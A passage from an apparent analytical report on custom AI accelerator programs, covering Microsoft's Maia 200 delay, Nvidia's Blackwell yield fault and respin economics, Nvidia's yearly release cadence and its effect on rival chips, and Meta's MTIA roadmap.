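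The claim that late features delayed the chip comes from a single report by The Information. Reuters attributes the claim to three people involved in the project, and the other outlets repeat the report without confirming it. Maia 200's arrival in January 2026 supports the schedule those people described, but does not show what caused the delay. Their forecast that Braga would fall well short of Nvidia's Blackwell looks less accurate, since XPU.pub puts Maia 200's raw performance close to Blackwell's, with much lower power use.

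The delay also raised doubts about the next chips. In early July 2025, The Information reported that Microsoft was planning a stopgap for 2027, probably called Maia 280, that would join two Braga chips (cited in Zafar, *Microsoft's In-House AI Chip Delayed As Firm Worried About Losing To NVIDIA*). GuruFocus said Clea would arrive after 2028. In October 2026, Microsoft announced Maia 300, with production deployment due to start in 2027 (Borkar and Dighe, *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture*, 2026). The Decoder had said Maia 300 was another name for Clea. If that is still right, Clea is back on its original schedule, but Microsoft may have given the name to a different design.

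### Preparing software and racks before first silicon

Microsoft says that AI models were running on Maia 200 within days of the first packaged part arriving. To make this possible, its engineers did much of the later work while the chip was still in design or at the factory.

Microsoft began with a detailed simulation of how language models compute and exchange data, and used it to develop the chip, network and software together. The software kit includes a simulator and a compiler, so programmers could prototype models before the chip was available, and engineers had programs ready to load when the samples arrived. According to XPU.pub, Maia 200 also seems to share its broad architecture with Maia 100, so some of the earlier software experience probably carried over.

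Microsoft also tested the rack's network and liquid-cooling unit early, either of which could otherwise have delayed installation after the chip worked. Maia 200 uses the same rack, power and mechanical standards as the GPU systems in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and it can go into either air-cooled or liquid-cooled data centers. Dighe and Levin say this avoids the need for special buildings or site configurations. The chips connect through standard Ethernet switches, which Microsoft can buy from several suppliers.

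Azure's existing management software handles firmware updates, fault detection and the setup of new machines. Without it, Microsoft would have had to build and test separate tools for Maia 200 before it could safely run the chip in large numbers.

Microsoft's claim about the time from first silicon to first rack is hard to evaluate because the company gives neither date and doesn't name the "comparable AI infrastructure programs". Maia 200 took less than four and a half months if those programs took nine months, or less than six months if they took a year. Meta's nine months for its second MTIA chip can't serve as the baseline because that period ended with the chip in production use, well beyond a first rack.

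The design delay may even have shortened this interval. If tape-out slipped by six months, the software, network and cooling teams had six more months to prepare before the first chip arrived. Measuring from first silicon includes the benefit of that extra time but not the delay that created it.

A first rack is also far from large-scale deployment, and Microsoft hasn't said how many Maia 200 chips it had installed by January. The company was short of electricity as well. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had spoken of chips "sitting in inventory" for lack of power, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Accelerators To Boost Cloud AI Independence*.

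## Nvidia's Blackwell mask change and the cost of a respin

In 2024 Nvidia changed the masks for Blackwell, then its newest generation of data center GPUs, after it had sent working samples to customers. Production slipped by about three months. Nvidia also had to write down inventory because wafers were already in the factory, whereas Microsoft's problems with Maia 200 came during design, when engineers could still correct faults on a computer.

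### A working chip with a low yield

Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing with the US securities regulator dated August 28, states in one sentence that the company had changed the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield, the share of manufactured chips that pass their tests. In October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at an event in Copenhagen that Blackwell worked but that a design flaw had made the yield low, which was "100% Nvidia's fault" (TechRadar's *100% Nvidia's fault* quotes the remarks from Reuters). He denied reports of tension with TSMC and credited the foundry with helping to restore production, according to PC Gamer. Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* adds that the flaw was in the processor die and that TSMC found it late. None of these statements identifies the circuit or layer at fault.

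A chip design can work and still yield poorly because no two copies are made exactly alike. Unlike a logic error, which affects every copy, a yield fault affects only some. For example, two wires that sit slightly too close together may print correctly on one die and touch on the next. Engineers can send the good chips to customers as samples, which is why Nvidia could ship samples in the same quarter it was losing material to low yield.

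If a wafer costs $20,000 and holds 60 large dies (round assumptions, not Nvidia's figures), an 80% yield gives 48 good dies at $417 each, and a 30% yield gives 18 at $1,111 each. The extra $694 per die is affordable for a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, but the company also gets 63% fewer chips from the same wafers, and in a shortage it can't simply buy more. If the fault only shows up after packaging, each bad unit also wastes its HBM and any good die next to the bad one.

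With the same assumptions, a new $30 million mask set pays for itself after about 43,000 good dies. A company that makes 30,000 a month recovers the money in six weeks. A startup that makes 500 a month would need seven years, so it should probably accept the low yield if it can get enough wafers.

### How far production slipped

In May 2024, Huang said that Blackwell would start shipping in the second quarter, according to Quartz. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, so that quarter ran from May to July. In early August, The Information reported a design flaw and a delay of three months or more, according to Fortune (2024). CRN's *Nvidia* mentions a report that the first Blackwell design would arrive in the fourth quarter instead of the third.

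In its August filing, Nvidia said it expected to start the production ramp in its fourth fiscal quarter, from November 2024 to January 2025, and to earn several billion dollars in Blackwell revenue that quarter. Nvidia presented this as consistent with its earlier plan to begin shipping in the second half of the year, although Fortune noted that it was at the late end of that range.

The length of the delay depends on whether samples count as shipping. Nvidia shipped samples in the second quarter. If Huang's statement in May referred to production chips, the delay was two quarters. Measured against the third-quarter date reported in the press, it was one quarter, which also fits The Information's report. Three months is the best single estimate, though Nvidia's August filing doesn't describe the change as a delay.

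Asked about the new fourth-quarter production date, Huang said he meant that Nvidia would be shipping chips then, not starting to make them, according to Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2024).

Huang said in late August that the mask change was complete and had required no functional changes, so Nvidia's engineers didn't have to redesign the logic. If Nvidia had started the first corrected wafers that week, the usual four to six months of fabrication and packaging would have produced finished chips between late December and late February. Nvidia's fourth quarter ended in late January, so shipping several billion dollars of chips by then would have been very difficult. Nvidia may have started corrected wafers earlier in the summer, or changed only some of the wiring layers and used partly finished wafers. It may also have sold the good chips made with the old masks. The public record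 doesn't show which of these it did.

By November, Nvidia was reporting that the new masks had improved yields and that production shipments were still due to begin that quarter.

### What Nvidia wrote down

When a company expects to sell stock for less than it cost, or not at all, it records the expected loss as an inventory provision. Nvidia's gross margin fell from 78.4% to 75.1% in the quarter to July 2024, which its finance chief, Colette Kress, attributed mainly to provisions for "low-yielding Blackwell material" and a larger share of new products in data center sales. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4* puts the inventory writedown at $908 million and attributes most of it to failed Blackwell parts.

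The $908 million is better read as an upper limit on the Blackwell loss in that quarter. Nvidia regularly makes provisions. It recorded $681 million in the quarter to October 2023, before Blackwell was in production, and $865 million in the quarter to October 2024, though it didn't say how much of that was for Blackwell. Some provisions also turn out to be too large. In the same quarter Nvidia reversed $106 million of them, after selling stock it had written down or settling purchase commitments for less than it expected.

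Blackwell also had problems with its racks, which people often confuse with the yield fault. From November 2024, The Information and other outlets reported overheating and faulty connections in Nvidia's new racks, each of which joins 72 Blackwell GPUs into one machine. Those faults were in the rack's cooling and cabling, so engineers could repair them without new masks. The yield fault would have delayed Blackwell even if the racks had worked perfectly. The distinction made little difference to customers waiting for a working system, but a respin could fix only the yield fault.

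### Wiring changes and transistor changes

The cost of a respin depends mostly on how deep in the chip the change goes. A factory makes the transistors first and then adds layers of metal wiring above them. A high-performance AI processor can have up to 19 of these metal layers, according to Wong and colleagues. Every layer needs at least one mask.

Engineers label versions of a chip with a letter and a number, starting with A0 for the first silicon. A small correction that changes only the wiring produces A1, and a larger one that changes the transistors usually produces B0.

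Designers prepare for wiring changes by scattering unused logic gates, called spare cells, across the chip. If a circuit turns out to need another gate, engineers connect a spare one by changing the lowest wiring layers, without changing the transistors. Before paying for new masks, they can test the repair on an existing chip by using a focused ion beam to cut wires and add new ones. This is slow work on one chip at a time, so teams mainly use it to confirm a change they already plan to make.

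A wiring change can also save factory time if the company has asked the foundry to hold some wafers after their transistors are finished. When the new wiring masks arrive, the foundry only has to complete these wafers. They must have been stopped before the lowest layer that changes. A spare-cell repair alters the bottom of the wiring, so it needs wafers stopped soon after the transistors were finished, while a repair near the top can use wafers that are almost done. The company has to choose the stopping point before it knows where the faults are, and if a fault turns out to be in the transistors, the held wafers are scrap.

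If the transistors change, the team usually needs a full mask set, and the wafers start again from bare silicon. Wong and colleagues note that a timing repair may also require a full mask set, even when the logic is correct.

Public prices for masks are rough. Wong and colleagues put one advanced mask set in the tens of millions of dollars, and *Design Conductor 2.0* gives a figure above $30 million for 2 nm. A set of wiring masks costs less than a full set, especially if only the upper layers change, because the wires there are wider and their masks are easier to make. A full pass through the factory at 3 nm or 2 nm takes three to five months, plus packaging, and wafers that already have their transistors take perhaps half of that.

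### Working out the cost

The cost of a respin has four parts:

cost = masks + engineering + scrapped wafers + (months of delay × value of a month's output)

A month's output is worth the gross profit on the chips that would have been sold, if the company sells chips, or the saving compared with the next best hardware it could get, if it uses its own.

The table below compares a cloud company with a startup. All the inputs are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a 3 nm accelerator:

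- A full mask set costs $30 million and the wiring masks alone cost $10 million.
- A full respin takes six months, as in the hypothetical 3 nm schedule. A wiring change with wafers in reserve takes three.
- The cloud company has 200 engineers working on the correction and the startup has 100, at $25,000 a month each.
- The cloud company started 2,000 production wafers before testing was complete, and the startup started 50. Each cost $20,000. A full respin scraps them all, while a wiring change saves the four-fifths that were on hold.
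- Each chip is worth $5,000 more to its maker than the alternative. The cloud company makes 30,000 a month and the startup 500.

| Cost ($ million) | Cloud company, full respin | Cloud company, wiring only | Startup, full respin | Startup, wiring only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Engineering | 30 | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Scrapped wafers | 40 | 8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Delay | 900 | 450 | 15 | 7.5 |
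| Total | 1,000 | 483 | 61 | 25 |

For the cloud company, delay is 90% of the cost of a full respin, and the masks are 3%. The company should therefore be willing to pay heavily for speed, including hot lots, spare wafers and a second team working on a different repair. Even if each chip were worth only $1,000 more than the alternative, instead of the assumed $5,000, the delay would cost $180 million, more than the other three items together.

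Masks make up about half of the startup's cost. The startup also has to find $46 million in cash for masks, engineers and wafers during six months with nothing to sell, which for many startups is the greater danger. A wiring change saves it $36 million, more than half of that on masks. The same change saves the cloud company $517 million, nearly all of it because the chips arrive three months sooner.

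A six-month delay costs more than a $30 million mask set once a month's output is worth over $5 million, or 1,000 chips a month at $5,000 each. Any accelerator program meant for large data centers far exceeds that.

Nvidia's figures follow the cloud company's pattern. The Blackwell masks probably cost tens of millions of dollars, and the writedown was up to $908 million. If "several billion" of quarterly revenue means about $5 billion, a three-month delay postponed about $3.8 billion of gross profit at Nvidia's 75% margin. Wong and colleagues similarly estimate that a three-month delay costs billions of dollars for the industry's largest chips.

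The gap has widened since then. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, or about $44 million an hour. At that rate, its revenue covers the price of a $30 million mask set every 41 minutes.

### How often first silicon is good enough

Only 5% of chip projects succeeded with first silicon in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), the latest edition of the design software company's survey with the Wilson Research Group. The sample was 604 people, of whom 320 worked on custom or standard chips and the rest on FPGAs. If all 320 answered this question, 5% is about 16 people, and sampling error alone would be roughly two percentage points either way. The fall is probably real because the recruitment method was the same in both years, but results from before 2024 came from a different pool of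 respondents and aren't directly comparable. Many designers of CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators took part, which makes the 2026 survey more relevant to accelerators than a general chip survey would be. Otherwise it has the same weaknesses as the 2024 edition. It also counts as failures both emergency redesigns and cheap wiring corrections that teams had planned from the start.

The lower figure adds only half a month to the expected delay in the hypothetical 3 nm schedule. A 95% chance of a six-month respin gives an expected delay of 5.7 months instead of 5.2, because most projects needed a correction even at 14%. A second respin would matter much more, since two would extend the fast program from 24 months to 36. Siemens EDA says the overwhelming majority of respondents reported multiple "spins" before production, but a project with two spins may have made only one correction after the original.

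### A program with one buyer and one chip

While Nvidia was fixing Blackwell, it kept selling Hopper, the previous generation. Its data center revenue rose from $26.3 billion in the quarter of the mask change to $30.8 billion in the next. Many customers who wanted Blackwell were willing to wait, and Nvidia expected demand to exceed supply for several quarters of its following fiscal year. Much of the revenue affected by the fault was therefore delayed rather than lost, and Hopper sales made up for part of it in the meantime.

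A custom program has only one customer, so it can't spread the damage in this way. If the chip is six months late, that customer still needs computing power and will probably buy or rent GPUs. Those GPUs take up the racks and electricity set aside for the custom chip, and they stay in use for years. When the corrected chip arrives, the customer may order fewer than it had planned. The chip also faces newer competition, since Nvidia now aims to release a new architecture every year.

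The fixed cost of a respin is also higher per chip for a custom design made in smaller numbers. A second $30 million mask set adds $30 to each chip if the maker makes a million, $150 if it makes 200,000, and $3,000 if it makes 10,000. An extra $3,000 per chip could eliminate most of the saving that justified a custom design.

A single buyer has an easier time in other respects. Nvidia's chips have to run software that its engineers have never seen, so a fault that affects one unusual operation can matter to some customer. A cloud company controls its own compiler and knows which models it will run. It can set the compiler to avoid a faulty operation, deploy the chip, and correct the fault in the next generation. This is less useful against a fault like Blackwell's, because software can't raise the yield. But a buyer mainly worried about time can accept expensive chips for the first few months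 while it waits for new masks.

A custom accelerator may also depend on fewer new chips that could delay it. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*, Huang said that a Blackwell computer needed seven different types of chip, all designed from scratch and brought into production at the same time. If each had an independent 90% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all seven would be ready on time would be only 48%. Microsoft reduced this risk for Maia 200 by using standard Ethernet switches from outside suppliers.

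Even so, the 2024 edition of the survey found that first-silicon success fell especially sharply among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the large cloud companies (Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*). Possible reasons are that these companies lack experience and that they care less about getting the first version right. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that large systems vendors designing chips for internal use budget for a respin from the start. Frank Schirrmeister, an executive at the design software company Synopsys, told the magazine that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins.

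Schirrmeister also said that 70% of respins in the 2024 survey came from design errors caused by specification changes. In a custom program, the buyer writes the specification, so it has some control over this risk. It can refuse late changes, but the chip may then be designed for the wrong workload, a risk Microsoft faced with Maia 200.

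## Nvidia's yearly releases and what they demand of rival chips

A custom chip's value depends partly on what Nvidia is selling when the chip arrives. In June 2024 Jensen Huang said Nvidia would upgrade its AI accelerators every year (King and Savov, 2024). Until then it had launched new chips about every two years, according to BTW Media. Nvidia has kept roughly to the faster schedule since, although each chip probably still takes about three years to develop.

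### From Blackwell to Feynman

The yearly releases alternate between new architectures (Blackwell, Rubin and Feynman) and "Ultra" upgrades, which keep the architecture and mainly add memory and computing power. A new architecture therefore still arrives about every two years, as it did before 2024.

| Generation | Type | Announced | Promised for | Volume shipments began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | New architecture | March 2024 | 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 |
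| Blackwell Ultra | Upgrade | June 2024 | Second half of 2025 | Around August 2025 |
| Rubin | New architecture | June 2024 | Second half of 2026 | August to October 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | Upgrade | June 2024 | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Feynman | New architecture | March 2025 | 2028 | Not yet due |

Blackwell was about a quarter late because of a yield fault, but Nvidia still reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter to January 2025. Blackwell Ultra arrived on schedule, and Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that production was running at full speed.

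Rubin was also on time. In 2024 Huang promised it for 2026, and in March 2025 he narrowed that to the second half of the year, according to GIXtools' *Nvidia details its GPU, CPU, and system roadmap*. Nvidia sells the chip in a rack called Vera Rubin NVL72, which holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's Vera CPUs. It began shipping the racks in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026 (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, 2026). They brought in $20 billion that quarter (Shilov, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026), or about 19% of data center revenue, so most of what Nvidia sold was still older hardware.

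Peddie (2026) gives an earlier date, describing Vera Rubin in *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote* as already shipping in March. He may have meant samples, as with Blackwell in 2024.

Volume shipments of Rubin started seven quarters, or 21 months, after those of Blackwell. Blackwell's delay shortened that gap, which would have been 24 months if Blackwell had arrived a quarter earlier.

Rubin Ultra is the least certain item on the roadmap. Nvidia designed a new 144-GPU rack for it, called Kyber. In July 2026, about three months after Huang had shown Kyber on stage, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the rack had slipped by more than 12 months to 2028 (summarized in The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, 2026). *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis blamed the midplane, a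 large circuit board inside the rack, and said Nvidia had dropped a stopgap design after customers objected.

Nvidia denied the Kyber delay (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). A week later Huang said the roadmap was intact but didn't address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Suppliers in Taiwan said a late rack was unlikely to change the chip roadmap (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*). Both sides could be right, since Nvidia could ship Rubin Ultra on time in its current rack, Oberon, and release Kyber later. In November Nvidia still planned Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028 (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

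### How a three-year chip can come out every year

Like Google with its TPUs, Nvidia works on several generations at once:

generations in progress = lead time ÷ cadence

With a lead time of 36 months and a release every 12 months, three generations are in progress at any time. When releases came every 24 months, the average was one and a half.

Nvidia doesn't publish its lead times, but the time between announcing a chip and shipping it gives a minimum. Rubin was already in development when Huang named it in June 2024, and it shipped at least 26 months later. Huang named Feynman at least 33 months before it could ship.

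Suppose a company releases a chip every September and follows the ordinary 36-month schedule for a 3 nm accelerator, with tape-out in month 21 and first silicon in month 26. In December 2026 its three projects would stand as follows:

| Release date | Work began | Month of project | Current work |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | September 2024 | 27 | Bring-up of first silicon |
| September 2028 | September 2025 | 15 | Logic design and verification |
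| September 2029 | September 2026 | 3 | Workload study |

Architects can move to the next chip once they have settled the current one, but any stage that lasts more than a year needs more than one team. Because the work before tape-out takes 21 months and a new chip is due every 12, the company needs 1.75 times as many designers as it would if it finished one chip before starting the next. Kerravala writes that Nvidia's yearly cadence takes thousands of engineers. Money is less of an obstacle for Nvidia. If each design costs $400 million, it spends that much a year on design, compared with the $9.2 billion in operating expenses that Nvidia reported for the latest quarter alone.

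Problems with one chip can take engineers away from the next, as happened with Google's TPUv3. Nvidia's Ultra versions reduce this risk because engineers can reuse logic they have already verified.

Overlapping projects also delay the use of lessons from each chip. In the schedule above, the 2027 chip reaches data centers in month 36, when the 2028 chip is in month 24 and has already taped out. If a weakness appears only in real use, the fix has to wait for the 2029 chip, unless the company pays for a respin or works around the problem in software. Engineers find other faults earlier, during laboratory bring-up, and may still have time to correct them in the 2028 design.

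For the same reason, a change of management takes years to affect Nvidia's products. Huang resigned in November 2026, and Kerravala thinks it is unclear who will now set the company's direction. With a three-year lead time, the first chip defined entirely under a new chief executive would arrive around the end of 2029.

### Factory bookings and reusable racks

Nvidia has to reserve factory capacity for each generation while the previous one is still selling. Its commitments to suppliers and customers reached $540 billion in November 2026, according to Shilov's report on the results. That is about 14 months of revenue at the current rate. Colette Kress, its finance chief and interim chief executive, said its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Some pay for new capacity at the suppliers. In November, for example, Nvidia announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics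 to expand production of substrates, the small boards that chips sit on inside their packages.

Memory suppliers have to keep to the schedule too. Each Rubin GPU needs eight stacks of HBM4, and each rack needs 576, according to 박 (2026), *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. By December 2026 Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, which takes at least 576,000 stacks a month. Rubin Ultra will use the newer HBM4e, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'*, so memory makers must increase HBM4 output while they prepare its replacement.

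Nvidia can make such large commitments because its customers commit as well. Peddie reports that in March Nvidia had $1 trillion in purchase orders for Blackwell and Vera Rubin through 2027. A company designing its first custom chip has to reserve wafers without orders from anyone else.

Reusing the rack saves time after the chips arrive. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, said in a talk that Vera Rubin NVL72 builds on the work for Grace Blackwell, the previous rack (published in Chinese by Andy730 as *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*). According to Kerravala, large cloud companies put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. Some of that improvement probably came from fixing problems in the first Blackwell racks, which overheated and had faulty connections.

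A yearly cadence is much easier to keep when only some of the parts change each year. Kyber would give up part of this advantage because it has a new layout and a new midplane. If SemiAnalysis is right, the rack is already a year behind its chip.

### What a delay costs a rival

Suppose a company plans a custom chip that will be twice as cost-effective as Nvidia's product on the day it arrives, meaning that it does twice as much work per dollar. If Nvidia's cost-effectiveness grows by a factor g each year and the custom chip arrives t years late, then

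remaining advantage = 2 ÷ gᵗ

With an illustrative g of 1.5, a six-month slip cuts the advantage to 1.63, and a one-year slip cuts it to 1.33. A slip of about 20 months eliminates it.

Nvidia's own figures imply a much higher rate. In July 2026 the company said that Vera Rubin would cut the cost per million tokens to about a tenth of that on its first Grace Blackwell rack (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). A tenfold gain over the 21 months between the two generations works out at 3.7 times a year. In March 2025 Nvidia had made a more modest claim, that the Rubin rack would be three times as fast as the Blackwell Ultra rack due a year before it. On that claim, g would be 3 if the price stayed the same and 1.5 if it doubled.

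| Nvidia's improvement per year | Six months late | One year late | Advantage gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (illustrative) | 1.63 | 1.33 | 20.5 months |
| 3 times (rack speed, same price) | 1.15 | 0.67 | 7.6 months |
| 3.7 times (Nvidia's cost per token) | 1.04 | 0.54 | 6.3 months |

The 3.7 figure is better treated as an upper limit, because Nvidia chose the comparison and gains of this size usually depend on the model and on how fast each user needs an answer. New software can also speed up the older racks after the comparison is made. For a buyer with mixed workloads, the true rate is probably well below 3.7 but could easily be above 1.5.

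The formula also treats progress as continuous, although it comes in steps. If a custom chip is due just after an Nvidia release, a six-month slip doesn't change the product it competes with on arrival, but it halves the time before the next release. If the chip is due just before a release, a slip of a few weeks can leave it competing with a product that is a full yearly step better.

The lead time matters even more than the slip. A team that starts today and needs three years has to beat the product Nvidia will sell three years from now. If Nvidia's cost-effectiveness grows 1.5 times a year, that product will be 3.4 times as cost-effective as today's, so a chip has to be 6.75 times as cost-effective as today's product to be twice as good as Nvidia's when it arrives. With a two-year lead time, 4.5 times is enough. A design twice as cost-effective as today's product would reach data centers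 in three years with 59% of Nvidia's cost-effectiveness.

Nvidia can be late as well. If Nvidia and its rival both slip by six months, the planned advantage stays at two.

### Do yearly releases defeat custom chips?

Huang introduced the yearly cycle to stay ahead of competitors, according to Techgoondu (2024). Buck argues that a cheaper chip lowers only one part of a data center's cost, while a rack that does ten times the work spreads the whole cost, including the building and power supply, over ten times as many tokens.

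A company that designs its own AI chip avoids most of Nvidia's markup, although it has to pay its engineers and usually a design partner. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, so a product that sells for $100 costs Nvidia about $25 to make. A company designing its own chip can also leave out features that its models don't use.

A custom chip can be twice as cost-effective as Nvidia's hardware without being twice as fast. As a rough illustration, suppose Nvidia's hardware makes up $60 of every $100 that a data center costs, and an equally fast custom chip costs 40% as much, or $24. The total falls to $64, which makes the custom chip 1.56 times as cost-effective. If tuning it for the company's own workload adds another 30%, the advantage rises to 2.03 times, about the figure assumed in the calculation above.

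Nvidia could respond by lowering its prices. If it halved them, its gross margin would still be about 50%, and the custom chip's advantage in this example would fall from 2.03 to 1.42. Even then, the custom program would have saved its owner money by lowering the price of every Nvidia chip the owner still bought.

A shortage of electricity helps Nvidia more, because a data center owner who can't get more power can't make up for less efficient chips by installing more of them. Suppose a data center brings in $200 of revenue for every $100 it costs. If custom chips save $36 of that cost on hardware but produce 30% fewer tokens per megawatt, the owner loses $60 in revenue. Nvidia says Vera Rubin produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Grace Blackwell, so a custom chip a generation behind could be a bad choice at any price for a company short of power.

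Buyers also have trouble putting new hardware into use every year. Paul, Cherney and Nellis (2026) reported in July on an internal Meta memo, which said that adopting the latest GPUs "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time". The quoted passage includes no figure for the lost time, and the cause may have been Blackwell's early rack problems more than the pace of releases. But if a buyer needs several months to deploy each new generation, it doesn't get the full yearly improvement, and a custom chip competes with the GPUs the buyer can actually run. Meta's own plan for a new chip about every six months will give its staff more of this work, unless the chips share racks and software.

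Older accelerators also keep their value longer than a yearly cycle suggests. Buck said that the rental price of Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, had gone up, and that Google still rented out Nvidia's older Volta chips. He has an interest in saying that Nvidia's products last, and prices may be high only because of the shortage. But while the shortage lasts, a custom chip can earn money without matching the newest GPU. The greater danger for a rival may be that Nvidia has already reserved the wafers and memory the rival needs.

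Yearly releases are therefore most dangerous to a custom program that runs late or releases its own chips too slowly. If the buyer's chips improve as fast as Nvidia's and come out every year, a twofold advantage falls to 1.33 before each new release and then returns to two. If they come out every two years, it falls to 0.89, and the custom chip is the worse choice for the last three or four months of each cycle. Nvidia seems to expect custom chips to survive. Through NVLink Fusion, it is working with the chip designer MediaTek to let other companies' accelerators run in its racks, which could spare those companies some of the work of designing their own racks.

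### AMD, Amazon and Tesla

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in the open market, announced a yearly release schedule in June 2024, a day after Huang's speech. It promised the MI325X for late 2024, the MI350 series for 2025 and the MI400 series for 2026. It delivered the first two on time, with MI325X production shipments in the last quarter of 2024 and the MI350 series in mid-2025. Like Blackwell Ultra, the MI325X was an upgrade of an existing chip, with more memory than the MI300X of December 2023. The MI400 series is a harder step because AMD planned to introduce it with Helios, its first complete rack.

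Amazon has cut the gap between Trainium releases from 26 months to 12. Cloud customers could rent the first Trainium chip from October 2022, Trainium2 from December 2024 and Trainium3 from December 2025. Amazon had promised Trainium3 for late 2025 and met that date. But its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told investors in October 2025 that larger volumes would follow in early 2026, so the gap between large-scale deployments of Trainium2 and Trainium3 was probably a little longer than 12 months.

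Tesla has the most ambitious target. In January 2026 Elon Musk said the company was aiming for a nine-month design cycle for the chips after AI5 and AI6, which it is developing mainly for cars and robots. If he meant a new chip every nine months and each one takes three years, Tesla would need four generations in progress at once. But the current chip, AI4, reached cars in early 2023, and Musk said in November 2025 that AI5 wouldn't be available in large volumes until mid-2027, more than four years later.

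## Meta's MTIA chips and the six-month release plan

Meta plans to release a new AI accelerator about every six months through 2027, twice as often as Nvidia. It announced the plan in March 2026, along with four chips it is developing with Broadcom: the MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500. A chip often reaches production two years after engineers forecast its workloads, so Meta hopes to keep its hardware better matched to its models by making smaller changes more often.

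### Chips designed for older models

Meta began developing its first MTIA chip in 2020 and planned a full rollout in 2022, but then decided not to use it widely (Joshi, *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*). *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that an in-house chip missed its internal targets in 2022, and that Meta bought Nvidia GPUs instead and redesigned several data centers to suit them. The two accounts probably describe the same chip, although Rijo treats it as a predecessor of the first MTIA.

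The second generation, now called MTIA 200, did much better. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it cost an average of 44% less to own and run than GPUs on the models Meta put into production. But Meta had designed it before ChatGPT set off the boom in large language models, and had intended it for recommendation models, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. When engineers tried a small language model, Llama 3 8B, the chip processed prompts acceptably but generated text too slowly. Its memory supplied about 205 gigabytes per second, while the MTIA 400's supplies 46 times as much.

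Recommendation models were changing too. One of Meta's five most important models grew from 140 million to 940 million calculations per item in the eight months between its first test on the MTIA 200 and its launch. The chip could still run it, along with two kinds of model that Meta developed after the design freeze. A flexible chip can therefore make up for some wrong forecasts, but not for such a large shortage of memory bandwidth.

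### The March 2026 plan

The table gives the status or date that Meta announced for each chip in March. The performance figures, in quadrillions of operations per second, are from the Tom's Hardware article *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference*.

| Chip | Main purpose | Status or promised date | HBM | 8-bit performance | 4-bit performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training recommendation models | In production | 216 GB | 1.2 | Not listed |
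| MTIA 400 | Recommendation and generative AI | Lab tests finished | 288 GB | 6 | 12 |
| MTIA 450 | Running generative AI | Mass deployment in early 2027 | 288 GB | 7 | 21 |
| MTIA 500 | Running generative AI | Mass deployment in 2027 | 384–512 GB | 10 | 30 |

Meta advertises a 25-fold increase in computing power from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 500, but this figure is based on comparing 8-bit calculations on the older chip with 4-bit calculations on the newer one. At 8 bits, the increase is about eightfold. Memory bandwidth increases 4.5-fold.

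Meta gave no deployment date for the 400. If the 500 arrives at the end of 2027, Meta will have released three more chips in the 21 months after the announcement, or one every seven months. That is close to the planned six-month interval, and it doesn't require Meta to develop each chip in six months. With a two-year lead time, Meta has about four generations in progress at once. The 450 and 500 were already in development when Meta presented the 400 at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, according to ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

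More frequent releases shorten the wait for a chip that can still accept a new feature, but the work after the design freeze takes as long as before. In the hypothetical 3 nm schedule, 15 months pass between tape-out and deployment. If the freeze comes three months before tape-out, a feature ready on the day of the freeze reaches data centers 18 months later. A feature finished just after the freeze has to wait for the next chip.

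| Time between releases | Shortest time to deployment (months) | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 18 | 30 | 42 |
| One year | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| Six months | 18 | 21 | 24 |

Moving from yearly to six-monthly releases saves three months on average and six at most.

### Replacing one chiplet at a time

Meta builds its accelerators from chiplets that it can upgrade separately, which makes the six-month release pace affordable. The MTIA 300 has one compute chiplet and two network chiplets, with stacks of HBM beside them. The 400 has two compute chiplets, two network chiplets and a new chiplet that connects the accelerator to its host CPU. The 500 will use the same types of chiplet, but with four smaller compute chiplets in place of the 400's two.

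If a network chiplet stays the same, engineers don't have to repeat its logic design, physical design or most of its verification, and the company doesn't need new masks for it. Engineers still have to check that it works with the new chiplets around it.

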